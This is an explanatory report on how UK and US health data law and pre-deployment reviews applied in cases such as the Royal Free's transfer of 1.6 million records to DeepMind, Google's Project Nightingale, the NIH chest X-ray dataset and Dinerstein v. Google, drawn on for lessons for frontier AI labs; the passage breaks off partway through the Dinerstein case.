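# What health data controversies teach frontier AI labs about reviewing systems before release

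## What rules govern patient data, and what is a pre-deployment review?

Since about 2015, technology companies have asked hospitals for detailed patient records to build and test clinical software, and hospitals have bought software that predicts which patients will get worse. Several of these projects ended in investigations or lawsuits over whether anyone outside had checked their purpose, legal basis or accuracy before work began. In an announcement carried in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, ruled that a London hospital trust had broken the law when it gave Google DeepMind the details of about 1.6 million patients.

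A pre-deployment review is any check required before data changes hands or anyone uses a system on real people or real systems. Frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have to decide which reviews their own products need. This is harder than it is for the maker of a kidney alert, because a general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks and its makers do not fix its uses when they build it. The health cases are simpler and depend on a few legal terms.

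### Why patient records get special protection

Patients have little choice about giving information to a doctor. NHS England notes in *Consent and confidential patient information* that consent is rarely "freely given" in a health setting, because staff can hardly treat someone without using information about them. English law protects patients in two separate ways.

The older protection for patient data is the common law duty of confidentiality, which judges developed case by case. Anyone who receives information in confidence needs legal authority to pass it on, usually the patient's consent, and the duty continues after the patient dies. Data protection law is newer and consists chiefly of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Health data is part of what the ICO calls special category data, which also includes data on racial or ethnic origin,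 according to the ICO's *What is special category data?* The health department, DHSC, says this data gets extra protection because its use could create significant risks.

A company that wants identifiable records must satisfy both bodies of law if its staff are not treating the patients. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, an official advice service for makers of health technology, tells developers this directly in *Using health data during technology development*.

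### The terms the cases depend on

The data controller decides why and how personal data is used, and the data processor acts only on the controller's instructions. If a hospital pays a company to store its X-rays, the hospital is the controller and the company is the processor. The controller carries most of the legal responsibility.

The two sides cannot settle the question through the labels in their contract alone. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) cites an ICO example from outside medicine. A car rental firm hires a tracking company to help recover its cars, and the tracking company uses its own secret knowledge to decide what data to collect and how to analyse it. That makes it more than a processor, even though the rental firm set the overall purpose. An AI developer that a hospital hires for expertise it lacks can easily be in the same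 position.

Direct care is the care of an identified patient by the people treating that patient, such as a ward nurse who checks a blood result before giving a drug. *Deploying your digital technology*, from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, excludes medical research, risk prediction, financial audit, and the testing or development of technology, whether before or after deployment. A doctor who acts on an alert is therefore giving direct care, but this does not extend to an engineer who uses the same records to improve the alert.

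Within direct care, staff can rely on implied consent, which means they share what colleagues need without asking, because the patient would expect it. A common example, from the National Data Guardian's *Supporting health and care professionals to share data*, is a family doctor who refers a patient to a hospital consultant. The National Data Guardian, the office that advises the English health service on the confidentiality of patient data, warned in *Reasonable expectations* that direct care is not "a catch-all" and that sharing has to match what the individual would reasonably expect. Nicola Byrne, as National Data Guardian, later complained of organisations that "falsely describe" other uses of patient data as direct care. She added that "calling something 'direct care' does not make it so," according to Local Government Lawyer's *National Data Guardian stresses need to be "straight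 with people"*.

"Consent" has different meanings under the duty of confidentiality and the UK GDPR. According to NHS England, implied consent applies only under the duty of confidentiality. A hospital treating a patient therefore relies on implied consent for confidentiality and on another legal basis, such as a public task, for data protection. It normally needs explicit consent to share confidential information for uses beyond the patient's own care.

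Purpose limitation bars an organisation from using data collected for one stated purpose for another that is incompatible with it. The ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation* gives the example of a GP who passes a patient list to a spouse's travel agency so that it can offer holidays to patients who need to recuperate. The ICO treats research under proper safeguards as compatible. For many other new uses, the organisation has to weigh the link to the original purpose, what people would expect and how the use might affect them. A company that receives records from a hospital cannot rely on the hospital's purpose. It needs its own lawful basis, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *All developers' guidance*.

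In March 2026, the ICO revised its advice on purpose limitation to reflect the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act also replaces the ICO with a new Information Commission. *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* (Markson, 2026) reported in July that the commission was due to take over later in the year.

De-identification means removing or masking details that identify a person, as when a hospital strips names and NHS numbers from scans before sending them to a university. It lowers the chance that a patient will be recognised but may not eliminate it. A rare illness can still identify a patient, as can other data the recipient already holds, so the Health Research Authority, in *What is confidential patient information and why is it used?*, judges identifiability case by case. Deleting the name from genetic data may achieve very little. Kagan, in *UK ICO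 Provides Guidance on Processing Sensitive Information*, summarises the ICO's position that a genetic analysis with enough markers to be unique to someone remains personal data even without a name attached.

### How British and American law differ

A UK controller has to show a legal basis, necessity and fair notice. For health data, the legal basis requires both one of six grounds in Article 6 of the UK GDPR and one of ten further conditions in Article 9. Necessity means that the project needs this data for its purpose, so wanting the whole database is not enough. A leaflet or web page may be enough notice if it makes clear who may receive the information, and the controller must tell people about a new purpose before using their data for it.

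The American law HIPAA covers health information held by care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them. It lets a hospital give identifiable records to a contractor, known as a business associate, once the two have a written agreement. *Business Associates*, from the US health department (HHS), sets out the terms. The contractor must safeguard the records and may use them to help the hospital carry out its functions, including data analysis and quality assurance. The contractor may also use them for its own management and administration, but not for other independent purposes.

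Under this arrangement, the hospital does not have to tell patients about the particular contractor. Matthew Fisher, a health lawyer interviewed by Relias Media, said that HIPAA allows many disclosures that patients never hear about. He added that these agreements often give the hospital a right to audit, but his contractor clients tell him that no hospital ever audits them. One lawyer's clients are a small sample, but the remark points to a weakness in these agreements, which protect patients after the records are shared only if somebody checks that the contractor is complying.

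Suppose a company offers to build a sepsis alert from a hospital's past, identifiable patient records. In England, building the alert doesn't count as direct care, so the parties can't rely on implied consent. They need explicit consent or an official exemption from the duty of confidentiality. They also need a legal basis under data protection law and must notify patients. In the United States, the hospital can sign a business associate agreement and send the files, as long as the company is doing the hospital's work. It is less clear what the rules allow if the company also wants to develop a product for other hospitals. Elizabeth Litten, another lawyer in the same article, called this one of the "gray areas of HIPAA".

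The gap widens when patients move the records themselves. HHS advises that once a hospital sends records to an app the patient has chosen, HIPAA no longer protects them, unless the app company is a provider or insurer under HIPAA or works on behalf of one. The hospital generally cannot refuse to send them, even if it worries about what the app will do with them. Other federal laws may still apply, and HHS's *Developer Portal* refers developers to some of them, including the Federal Trade Commission's rule on health data breaches. Unlike HIPAA, which applies to certain kinds of organisation, the UK GDPR applies to whoever decides how to use the data. An app company that holds British patients' records is therefore a controller, just as a hospital is.

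### The kinds of pre-deployment review

Six kinds of review come up repeatedly in the health cases. In their English form they work as follows.

- A data protection impact assessment (DPIA), called a privacy impact assessment in older practice, examines what a project will do with personal data, whether that is necessary and proportionate, and what risks it poses to people. The controller writes it, and it stops a project only if the controller heeds it or the ICO steps in.
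- Research ethics and confidentiality approval comes from outside the project. An ethics committee reviews the study, and the Confidentiality Advisory Group considers whether the public interest justifies using identifiable records without consent; a refusal blocks that use.
- Medical device registration applies to software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. The maker must register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) before putting it on the market, and the agency can prosecute a maker who does not comply.
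- A security assessment examines whether an organisation can hold NHS data safely. The organisation fills in NHS England's Data Security and Protection Toolkit about itself, and a poor result can hold up a project when other approvals depend on it.
- A de-identification check asks whether the recipient could work out who the patients are. The controller usually makes it, and a failure sends the project back to the rules for identifiable data without necessarily ending it.
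- External validation tests a model on patients or cases its developer did not use, preferably with independent people running the test. No general rule demands it, so it stops a project only when a buyer or a regulator insists on seeing the results.

The DPIA is often a weaker check than it appears. Article 35(1) of the UK GDPR, which appears in the ICO's *When do we need to do a DPIA?*, requires the controller to do the assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. But the controller must consult the ICO only if a high risk remains after it has done what it can to reduce it, so a controller that rates its own remaining risk as low does not have to consult. A controller that does consult must wait for an answer, which the ICO aims to give within eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases. The ICO can limit or ban the processing.

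Confidentiality approval has more force. Lawyers call it section 251 support, after the section of the NHS Act 2006 that created it. The Health Research Authority decides on research applications and the health secretary on most others, both with the Group's advice. Under the Health Research Authority's *Standard conditions of support*, the applicant may use the records only for the purposes in the application. The approvals also depend on one another. In one case in the Health Research Authority's *Sub Committee Minutes May 2023* (2023), the Group made its support conditional on a favourable ethics opinion and a pass on the security toolkit.

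Regulators differ on whether developing a data-driven tool counts as research. The Health Research Authority would very likely treat it as research, which requires approval. The ICO regards the same work as commercial product development, so a developer who needs research approval may still not qualify for the exemptions that data protection law gives to researchers.

Medical devices face more outside scrutiny as their risk rises. The UK government's *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025) explains that makers of low-risk devices declare their own products compliant, while independent organisations called Approved Bodies assess medium- and high-risk devices, including their clinical evidence. A device's risk class depends on the purpose its maker states. NHS rules also require the developer and the hospital adopting the software to each carry out a clinical risk assessment.

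External validation, which means testing a system on outside data, has the weakest legal basis of the six. In *Using data during your digital technology lifecycle*, the AI and Digital Regulations Service tells developers that they must show a technology is safe and effective before deploying it in clinical care, but lists external validation as best practice, not a legal duty. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, on a programme that tries out ways of regulating medical AI, concludes that controlled testing alone does not sufficiently reproduce real-world performance. This supports staged release, in which an organisation widens a system's use in steps and takes each step only if the results of the previous one allow it.

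### Deployment discipline and the frontier labs

Deployment discipline means not using a system until it has passed stated checks, and stopping if it fails them. A hospital or company can have every review in the list and still lack this discipline, for instance if it starts transferring data before the assessment is finished.

Health data cases are relevant to frontier labs for three reasons. First, some of the same companies are involved. Google DeepMind, which received the Royal Free's records, is now a frontier lab. Second, health data is as sensitive as any that people share, and they now share it with general-purpose models too. The government's background paper cites a survey estimate that just under one in ten people use chatbots built on large language models as their most frequent source of health information. Third, regulators have left a written record, such as the undertaking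 listed in the ICO's *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust* (2017), so outsiders can compare what the parties promised with what the regulator found.

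## What went wrong when the Royal Free gave DeepMind 1.6 million patient records?

In November 2015, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust (the Trust) began sending DeepMind more than five years of identifiable patient records for a phone app that dealt with a single condition. Nobody outside the two organisations had asked beforehand whether the app needed so much data or what the legal basis for the transfer was. Much of the later argument was about whether testing software on patients' records counts as caring for them.

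### From the first approach to the new contract

In July 2015, clinicians at the Royal Free approached DeepMind about building software with patient data. DeepMind had no experience of providing healthcare, as Powles and Hodson note in their history of the deal's first year. The approach led to Streams, an app that warns hospital staff of acute kidney injury (AKI), a rapid loss of kidney function that can lead to dialysis or death.

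The Streams app ran an algorithm that NHS England had issued to hospitals in 2014, and did not use machine learning. The algorithm compares a patient's latest creatinine result with earlier ones. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a rise is a warning sign. Hospitals could already generate this alert, but it often failed to reach a suitable clinician in time, according to the *Streams Project Privacy Impact Assessment* (2016). Streams would show the alert on that clinician's phone, next to the patient's history.

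The Trust and Google UK signed an eight-page information sharing agreement on 29 September 2015. *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, a law firm's account on Inside Privacy, gives the date as 30 September. The Trust started its privacy impact assessment on 8 October, after signing the agreement. Records began to flow to a data centre that Google had hired for DeepMind on 18 November.

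The Trust then tested a prototype on live data for a total of thirteen days in the first six months that DeepMind held the records, on 14–16 December 2015, 6–12 February 2016 and 9–11 May 2016. These dates come from Royal Free London's *Request for information* (2016), a letter in which the Trust's medical director, Stephen Powis, answered questions from the National Data Guardian.

DeepMind announced the project on 24 February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held or that they identified patients. The public learned the scale from *New Scientist* on 29 April, seven months after the signing. In May, the ICO opened an investigation, and Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, wrote to the Trust.

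On 10 November 2016, the Trust and DeepMind replaced the original contract with a five-year agreement. Royal Free London's *Request for Information* (2016), a later letter to Caldicott, describes the new terms as clearer about what DeepMind would do. The parties published the terms with few redactions, and the Trust put up posters and produced leaflets about its use of patient data. By then DeepMind had held the records for a year. Streams went live in January 2017, and the ICO ruled on 3 July.

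### Everyone's records for a kidney app

The Trust said that acute kidney injury affects more than one in six in-patients, but DeepMind received data on far more people. The records covered every admission, discharge and transfer at the Trust's hospitals since 2010 and every blood test from the previous five years. They also included diagnoses unrelated to the kidneys, such as broken bones.

Powles and Hodson reasoned that as many as five in six patients might never have the direct care relationship with DeepMind that the parties claimed. They acknowledged that the number was very unclear, and that the app also monitored people who did not turn out to have acute kidney injury. Five in six is probably too low, because the Trust's figure behind the estimate was for in-patients, while the data included people who had only visited the emergency department or had a blood test.

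Royal Free London gave clinical and technical reasons for sending so much data. The national algorithm needs one year of earlier creatinine results, but a doctor treating AKI often wants to know more of the patient's history, such as a kidney transplant or four earlier episodes in three years. The Trust argued that without the full history, a patient who came into hospital could suffer avoidable harm once staff were using the app. It also said that it could not have built Streams on top of existing NHS systems, so the app needed its own data store. medConfidential, a patient privacy campaign group, later drew a similar explanation from the legal audit, which was that DeepMind kept a copy of everyone's data because the hospital's systems could not supply it live.

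That is a reasonable case for an app in daily use. It is much weaker for a thirteen-day trial of a prototype that staff were not yet supposed to rely on. The tests covered things like wireless connections and whether the app showed the same details as the hospital's own systems. A far smaller set of records would probably have been enough for that.

The contract also covered much more than the app. Besides AKI alerts, it let DeepMind develop tools for detection, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". It also mentioned Patient Rescue, a platform that would provide "analytics as a service" to NHS hospitals. Powles and Hodson found no term limiting the use of AI on the records and little legal backing for DeepMind's promise never to link them to Google accounts or products. Yet according to medConfidential's (2016) timeline, a Trust spokesman told TechCrunch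 in May 2016 that the agreement made it impossible for DeepMind to apply AI to the data.

After the disclosure, both parties insisted that they were only building a kidney app, but in January 2016 they had signed a legally non-binding memorandum about future projects that included predicting deaths and readmissions, managing beds and reading heart traces during labour. The memorandum became public in June through a freedom of information request. In July, Powis told Caldicott that the research goals extended to patient deterioration in general, but that any such research would use anonymised or pseudonymised data and would need approval first.

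There is no evidence that DeepMind used the records for any of this. The broad wording still mattered, because patients had only the company's public assurances that it would not.

### The checks the parties made and the bodies they did not ask

According to Powles and Hodson, the Trust and DeepMind did not consult the ICO, the Confidentiality Advisory Group or the MHRA (the device regulator) about the transfer. Any of the three could have questioned the plan before November 2015.

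They knew how to seek ethics approval, having applied for it for a separate research project on acute kidney injury in the same month that the data transfer began. By July 2016 they were still waiting for further approvals and had not begun that project. They treated it as research and Streams as care, so only the research project went to an outside committee.

They also disagreed with their critics about device registration. Powles and Hodson say the law required registration before the first live tests in December 2015, and that DeepMind stopped using Streams in July 2016 until it had registered the device several months later. The Trust told Caldicott it was working with the MHRA so that Streams would comply when it was ready for full release. It regarded the tests as part of the safety process any hospital must complete before switching on a new IT system.

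The only external check before the transfer was the information governance toolkit, a security self-assessment that about 1,500 outside organisations had used. DeepMind gave itself full marks at level 3, according to the Trust. NHS Digital, which required the toolkit, did a desk-based review of DeepMind's assessment in December 2015, after the transfer had begun, and later inspected the data centre in person.

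These checks covered only whether the computers could hold NHS data safely. NHS Digital had no remit to examine the flow of records from the Trust to Google, the terms of the agreement or any other part of Google, so a company could pass with full marks even if it had no legal basis for holding the data.

The privacy impact assessment should have examined the legal basis for sharing the data and how much was shared. But it began after the terms were fixed, and Powles and Hodson found that it ignored the historical records and the patients who would never have the blood test that triggers the algorithm.

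A second version, the six-page *Streams Project Privacy Impact Assessment* from November 2016, was not much better on this point. The longest of its sixteen answers covers encryption, staff training and how to wipe a lost phone. The form explains that old GP and outpatient tests would serve as a baseline if a patient came into hospital later, and it provides for a list of people who had opted out. It does not give the number of patients affected or discuss whether the app could work with less data.

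One question was whether the project involved new arrangements for access or disclosure. The answer given was no, although an outside company had started receiving the records a year earlier. Another answer included a promise that the data would not go to third parties, which makes sense only if DeepMind was not a third party.

### Was testing the app direct care?

The Trust had neither explicit consent nor an official exemption from the duty of confidentiality, so it relied on implied consent for direct care. Powis argued that Streams was a tool for clinicians to use while treating patients, not a research tool that looks for trends across a population.

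In October 2016, Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, wrote to the ICO that implied consent was not an appropriate basis for sharing the records because nobody was using Streams to treat patients yet (*The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind*, 2016). The Trust had told her that it had only run small tests of a prototype. She also pointed out that DeepMind had received GP blood test results that the published contract did not cover, and that the GPs, not the Trust, were the controllers of that data.

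In the same letter, Caldicott proposed asking the Trust to consider taking the records back and suspending the monthly updates, since the Trust was not using the app. Her office had no statutory powers at the time, so she could only have recommended this. She did not mention the proposal in her December letter to the Trust.

That December letter, the National Data Guardian's *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), focuses on the principle that work to develop new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even if the finished product will provide it. Powis (2016) replied within a week that Caldicott had misunderstood. He said the Trust had used identifiable data only to test Streams in a live setting before full deployment, not to develop it.

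This is hard to reconcile with his July letter, which said the tests had "a focus on refining the design and functionality of the application", work that most people would call development. Either way, Caldicott did not accept that the distinction helped the Trust. She replied in February 2017 that staff could not rely on Streams while it was being tested, so any part it played in care was "limited and secondary to the purpose of the data transfer".

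Sky News made the February letter public in May, as Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017) reported. Royal Free London responded in its *Statement re DeepMind data processing agreement during testing phase Streams app* that hospitals routinely check new systems with real patient data and that no responsible hospital would deploy an untested one. Caldicott had already agreed that safety testing mattered, but she argued that people who came in for treatment would not have expected their records to be used this way, however sensible the test.

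The Trust deserves some sympathy, because the rules for testing were unclear. In August 2018, more than a year after the ruling, the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, wrote in *Common law duty of confidentiality and the Royal Free London* (2018) that she knew of no guidance that specifically told health organisations how to avoid breaching confidentiality when introducing such technology. She asked Caldicott for help with this problem. But the Trust could have asked for help with it in 2015, before it sent the data.

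Some doubt about implied consent remained even when the app was in live use. In emails with Simon Gray, the director of Caldicott's office, Victoria Cetinkaya, a senior policy officer at the ICO, asked whether implied consent could cover more than a million records in the working app (Gray and Cetinkaya, 2017). Most of these patients would never have a decision made about their own care as a result. Gray gave her informal guidance by phone.

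### What the ICO found

Denham explained her reasons in a letter to the Trust. The Trust had breached four of the eight principles in the Data Protection Act 1998, the law then in force, according to Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* (2017), which quotes the letter.

- **Principle one, fair and lawful processing.** The Trust had not properly told patients about the tests and had no valid basis under the duty of confidence. Someone who went to the emergency department would not expect a third party to have their data for testing a new mobile app.
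- **Principle three, data that is adequate, relevant and not excessive.** The Trust had not shown that the tests needed 1.6 million records.
- **Principle six, patients' rights.** People who did not know about the use of their records "could not take steps to object".
- **Principle seven, technical and organisational controls.** This includes the contract with a processor. The 2015 agreement did not do enough to keep the data to a minimum or to limit its purpose.

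Accounts of the ICO's third finding differ slightly. Digital Health reports that the ICO found the number of records excessive. Inside Privacy reports that the Trust had not shown that the number was necessary and proportionate, and that the number was "potentially excessive". Even under this narrower version, the hospital had to be able to justify the number of records before sending them.

The ICO asked the Trust to sign an undertaking with four main commitments. The Trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials, and explain how it would respect confidentiality in them. It also had to complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an outside audit, which the ICO could publish.

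The ICO did not fine the Trust. It could impose fines of up to £500,000, but only for a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* doubted that this one would have qualified. The Trust could also keep using the records in Streams while it fixed the problems.

*ICO Ruling on Royal Free and Google DeepMind Trial* (2017), published by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, suggested that cynics might conclude that a hospital that breaks the law with good intentions "will suffer no real penalty", because the undertaking only required the Trust to obey the law it had already broken. This is mostly fair, though the audit was an extra burden and the Trust now had a public finding against it.

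The Trust accepted the findings but maintained that it had kept control of patient information and used it only for care and safety. DeepMind also admitted mistakes, which it attributed partly to its wish for quick results. Its co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, and clinical lead, Dominic King, wrote that they had thought of Streams as technology for clinicians and had not seen that it should also be accountable to patients and the public.

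### Was DeepMind only a processor?

The ICO ruled against the Trust alone. ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* explains that only the controller was liable for breaches under the 1998 Act. The GDPR would extend liability to processors the following year. DeepMind's liability under the 1998 Act therefore depended on whether it really was just a processor, as the contract stated.

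Powles and Hodson argued in March 2017 that DeepMind was probably a joint controller of the patient data. The Trust had hired DeepMind for expertise it lacked, and DeepMind seemed to have considerable freedom over how it stored, structured and formatted the records. In its answers to freedom of information requests, the Trust had never shown that it understood the details of this work.

They also thought the contract was too vague to make DeepMind a processor even on paper, because it did not clearly bind the company to act only on the Trust's instructions. Caldicott's panel similarly thought that parts of the agreement looked like a deal between two controllers, and so lacked some of the necessary controls.

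The Trust had already rejected this reading. In July 2016 it told Caldicott that it had drafted the agreement jointly with DeepMind, using ICO guidance, and that the agreement allowed DeepMind to act only on the Trust's instructions.

When the paper came out, the two organisations said in a joint statement that it "completely misrepresents the reality" of how the NHS processes data, according to *Google DeepMind's NHS deal under scrutiny*. They said it was wrong to treat this kind of agreement as unprecedented. DeepMind staff later sent the journal a formal response with 47 points of disagreement. They complained that the paper dwelt on a contract the parties had since replaced, and argued that the ICO had reached completely different conclusions on some matters.

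The two authors replied that they had deliberately limited themselves to the first contract. The parties had dropped it about halfway through its two-year term, which gave little reason to think it was sound. They also denied accusing DeepMind of secret or illegal data mining. They objected that nothing in the contract would have prevented misuse, and that clinicians' wanting a transfer does not make it lawful.

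The ICO disagreed with the authors about DeepMind's status, though. Denham told the Trust that its relationship with DeepMind was "one of a data controller to a data processor", and that the Trust had kept its responsibilities as controller throughout. The authors replied that she had accepted the parties' own label without giving evidence for it. DeepMind (2017) cited the ICO's position in its defence, and the review panel it had set up also treated the company as a processor.

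A&O Shearman went further and called DeepMind's involvement "in many ways, a red herring". Even if the Trust had built and tested Streams by itself, it would have failed to inform patients, the tests would have fallen outside direct care, and it would have had no clear way around the need for consent.

This is right about most of the ruling but works less well for principle seven, because a hospital that builds its own app has no contract with a processor. Patients' expectations also depend on who holds their records, and Denham's example was about a third party having access to them. Calling DeepMind a processor also understates its role, since it helped write the agreement whose controls the ICO found inadequate.

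### What the legal audit covered

The Trust hired the law firm Linklaters to carry out the audit the ICO required, and published the results in June 2018. Linklaters concluded that the Trust's use of Streams was lawful. According to Royal Free London, it also found that DeepMind used the data only to provide Streams, under the Trust's direction, and found no reason to doubt the security of the records. It confirmed that the app used a simple decision tree and contained no AI.

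*Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (King, 2018) lists three recommendations that Linklaters made about DeepMind. The contract should require DeepMind to warn the Trust if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law. DeepMind should keep checking what staff with remote access do, and the Trust should end the 2016 memorandum.

The audit did not revisit the original transfer. The ICO had asked for "an audit of the trial", but King described the task as an audit of the Trust's "current data processing arrangements". medConfidential pointed to passages in which Linklaters ruled out reviewing problems from before its appointment and did not explain why the Trust had needed 1.6 million records. The group fiercely criticised the project, but it gave page numbers, and its account fits King's description of the scope. The finding that Streams was lawful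 in 2018 therefore doesn't contradict the finding that the 2015 and 2016 tests were unlawful.

Caldicott also objected to Linklaters' legal reasoning. The firm had argued that a disclosure does not breach confidence if it would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. Caldicott replied that the test should be what the patient would reasonably expect (National Data Guardian, 2018). She was surprised that the lawyers relied so heavily on a case that concerned anonymised data and was decided before the Human Rights Act came into force. She rejected their view that a breach requires harm beyond the loss of privacy. But she had no power to rule on the common law, and said that this was a matter for the courts.

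She accepted the evidence that Streams helped clinicians find patients who needed attention, but questioned whether it was proportionate to hold so many people's data for the benefit of relatively few. She compared the app to risk stratification, in which the NHS searches a population's records for people at high risk. Her office later told the ICO that organisations doing this should consider whether they can leave out patients with very little chance of being selected. The Trust had not considered this for Streams in either of its two privacy assessments.

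The ICO closed the case in July 2019, saying that the Trust had completed everything in the undertaking and that the ICO had no outstanding concerns about "the current processing of personal data within Streams". A month later, Caldicott repeated in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use* that implied consent had not been an appropriate basis for sharing the records in the first place. By then the Streams team was moving to Google Health, and in September the Trust signed new contracts with Google Health to replace those with DeepMind.

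## What happened when US patient data reached technology firms?

Much of what got the Royal Free into trouble is legal in the United States, where a hospital with a business associate agreement can send identifiable records to a company without telling patients. Patients who object have little recourse because HIPAA does not let them sue over violations. Four disputes over health data that technology firms had received became public or reached a decision between 2017 and 2023, and only the one about a drug-discount app ended in a penalty.

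### Project Nightingale

In August 2018, Ascension, the second-largest health system in the United States, signed a business associate agreement with Google. The public learned about the work that followed, code-named Project Nightingale, fifteen months later from the *Wall Street Journal*. A 2020 press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren, Blumenthal, Cassidy Press Giant Health Systems Provider Ascension on Patient Data-Sharing*, puts the number of patients at roughly 50 million, in 21 states. When senators asked Google for the number, it referred them to Ascension.

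In *Our partnership with Ascension*, the Google Cloud executive Tariq Shaukat (2019) wrote that Google was moving Ascension's data systems to its cloud, supplying office software and building tools for doctors and nurses. The tool in the pilot let doctors search patient records across several incompatible systems at once, using ordinary clinical abbreviations. Ascension (2019) described its plans more broadly, saying it was exploring AI that might improve clinical quality, patient safety and "consumer and provider satisfaction".

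Patients got no specific notice. Google (2019) replied to the senators that informing patients was Ascension's responsibility and that it understood Ascension had given them a notice of privacy practices.

The claim that doctors did not know about the project either is only partly right. According to Shaukat, Ascension had briefed clinical leaders, held webinars across the organisation and involved many front-line nurses and clinicians, though many other doctors may have heard nothing. Warren's office, citing *The Guardian*, noted that some Ascension employees had also raised concerns about the project's secrecy and security.

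Google denied that the project was secret and pointed to its July 2019 earnings call, where it had said that its AI was helping "healthcare organizations like Ascension improve the healthcare experience and outcomes". That would have told investors that Ascension was a customer, without telling patients that Google held their diagnoses.

Google mainly defended the arrangement as ordinary outsourcing. It told the senators that patients do not choose whether their hospital uses a billing company, and that letting them opt out of the cloud could be dangerous because doctors would have to look for different patients in different systems. Google said it could not use the records for advertising or combine them with its consumer data. Ascension approved each Google employee who had access. Google had built and tested the search tool without Ascension's data before the pilot, and the records did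 not go into the underlying models.

These are substantial limits, and no evidence has emerged that Google broke them. But Google avoided some of the questions from the senators, two Democrats and a Republican. They asked whether the contract restricted Ascension from telling patients about the deal, and Google replied that it understood Ascension had disclosed the agreement. They asked whether Google had informed any regulator, and Google said it was happy to cooperate with questions. The senators had complained in their first letter that patients could not opt out, according to the Office of Senator Bill Cassidy (2019). In March 2020, they wrote to Ascension to ask for the details Google had not supplied.

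The Office for Civil Rights, the part of HHS that enforces HIPAA, opened an inquiry the day after the *Journal*'s story. McKnight's Senior Living reported that the office's director, Roger Severino, wanted to know more about "this mass collection of individuals' medical records". Ascension said all the work complied with HIPAA, according to Merrill Foto News' *"Project Nightingale" now facing federal inquiry*.

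A search found no published outcome of the inquiry. In July 2021, the journalist Todd Feathers asked HHS for its questions to the two companies and their answers (*Project Nightingale investigation documents*, 2021). The last HHS update on the request's public page lists the request as "In Process".

HIPAA allows a hospital to give a contractor only the minimum information necessary for the job. The number of records is easier to defend here than it was for Streams, because a hospital that moves its whole database to the cloud has to send every record. It is harder to say how much Google's engineers needed to see. Google said the engineers used the records to configure and tune the system, since every hospital's data is different, and Shaukat acknowledged that some of the tools were still in early testing. Caldicott had refused to treat testing of this kind as direct care in England. Under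 HIPAA it may well count as work for the hospital, but the Office for Civil Rights does not seem to have published a view.

### The chest X-rays Google nearly published

Four days after the Nightingale story broke, the *Washington Post* reported on an older Google project. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had given Google more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Google planned to host them in its cloud for AI researchers and use them to demonstrate its TensorFlow software, according to AuntMinnie's *Google pulled out of NIH x-ray dataset project in 2017*.

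Two days before Google was due to post the chest X-rays, NIH phoned to warn that some still contained details that could identify patients. Google cancelled the project. *Google Almost Made 100,000 Chest X-Rays Public* (Price, 2019) quotes the *Post* as saying that its evidence was a set of emails and an interview with one anonymous person.

Staff at Google and NIH had worked together to remove personal information from the images, but they had missed dates and jewellery, according to Health Imaging's *Google axed release of vast x-ray dataset following NIH privacy concerns*. The scans came from about 30,000 patients at a single research hospital, many of them with advanced lung disease. Even without a name, a relative or colleague who knew when someone had been there might have been able to pick out the right scan.

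The Free Press Journal's *Playing with our medical records* reports that Google's researchers had also obtained no legal agreements covering patients' privacy. The article is a second-hand account and does not specify which agreements were missing. An obvious candidate is a data use agreement, which sets out what a recipient may do with research data and bars the recipient from identifying anyone.

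Advisory Board (2019) reported that Google's spokesman, Michael Moeschler, said the company had decided not to host the images "out of an abundance of caution". That description is generous, since the decision followed a warning from NIH, which had supplied the images. NIH said that Google was one of several cloud providers it had worked with. NIH finished cleaning the images and released them itself in September 2017, without having an outside company review them, and announced at the time that the dataset had been "rigorously screened". Google Cloud now offers access to the de-identified version.

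NIH's call to Google kept the images off the internet, where anyone could have copied them before Google took them down. But NIH had already given Google scans that might identify patients, and the call could not undo that mistake.

### Dinerstein v. Google and the problem of dates

Exact dates also caused trouble in a Google project with the University of Chicago. Under an agreement from December 2016, the university gave Google the records of every adult who had used its hospital between January 2010 and June 2016. The two wanted to train models to predict readmissions and other medical events. The records included diagnoses, procedures, medications and laboratory results, and the university described them as de-identified.

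A second hospital system, at the University of California, San Francisco, supplied records for the same research. Only Chicago's records included dates of service and staff's free-text notes about patients.

Google publicly announced its partnership with the university in May 2017, and the two published their results in early 2018. Patients had also signed a form that let the hospital share their information for research if an ethics board had approved it and found the risk minimal. Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015, nevertheless sued the university and Google on behalf of all the patients. The arguments appear in the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020).

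His re-identification argument relied on data Google already had. A record without a name might show that a patient arrived at the hospital on a particular afternoon and came back two weeks later. Many people carry phones with Google apps that report their location, so Google could look for account holders who were in the building both times. Each extra date shortens the list, and a doctor's note about the patient's job or family might be enough to identify them. Most other recipients of the same records could not do this because they have no location data to compare.

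Dinerstein also cited studies in which researchers without Google's resources had put names back on health records, in one case for 43% of patients. He said nobody had independently checked how the university redacted the notes. He did not allege that Google had identified anyone.

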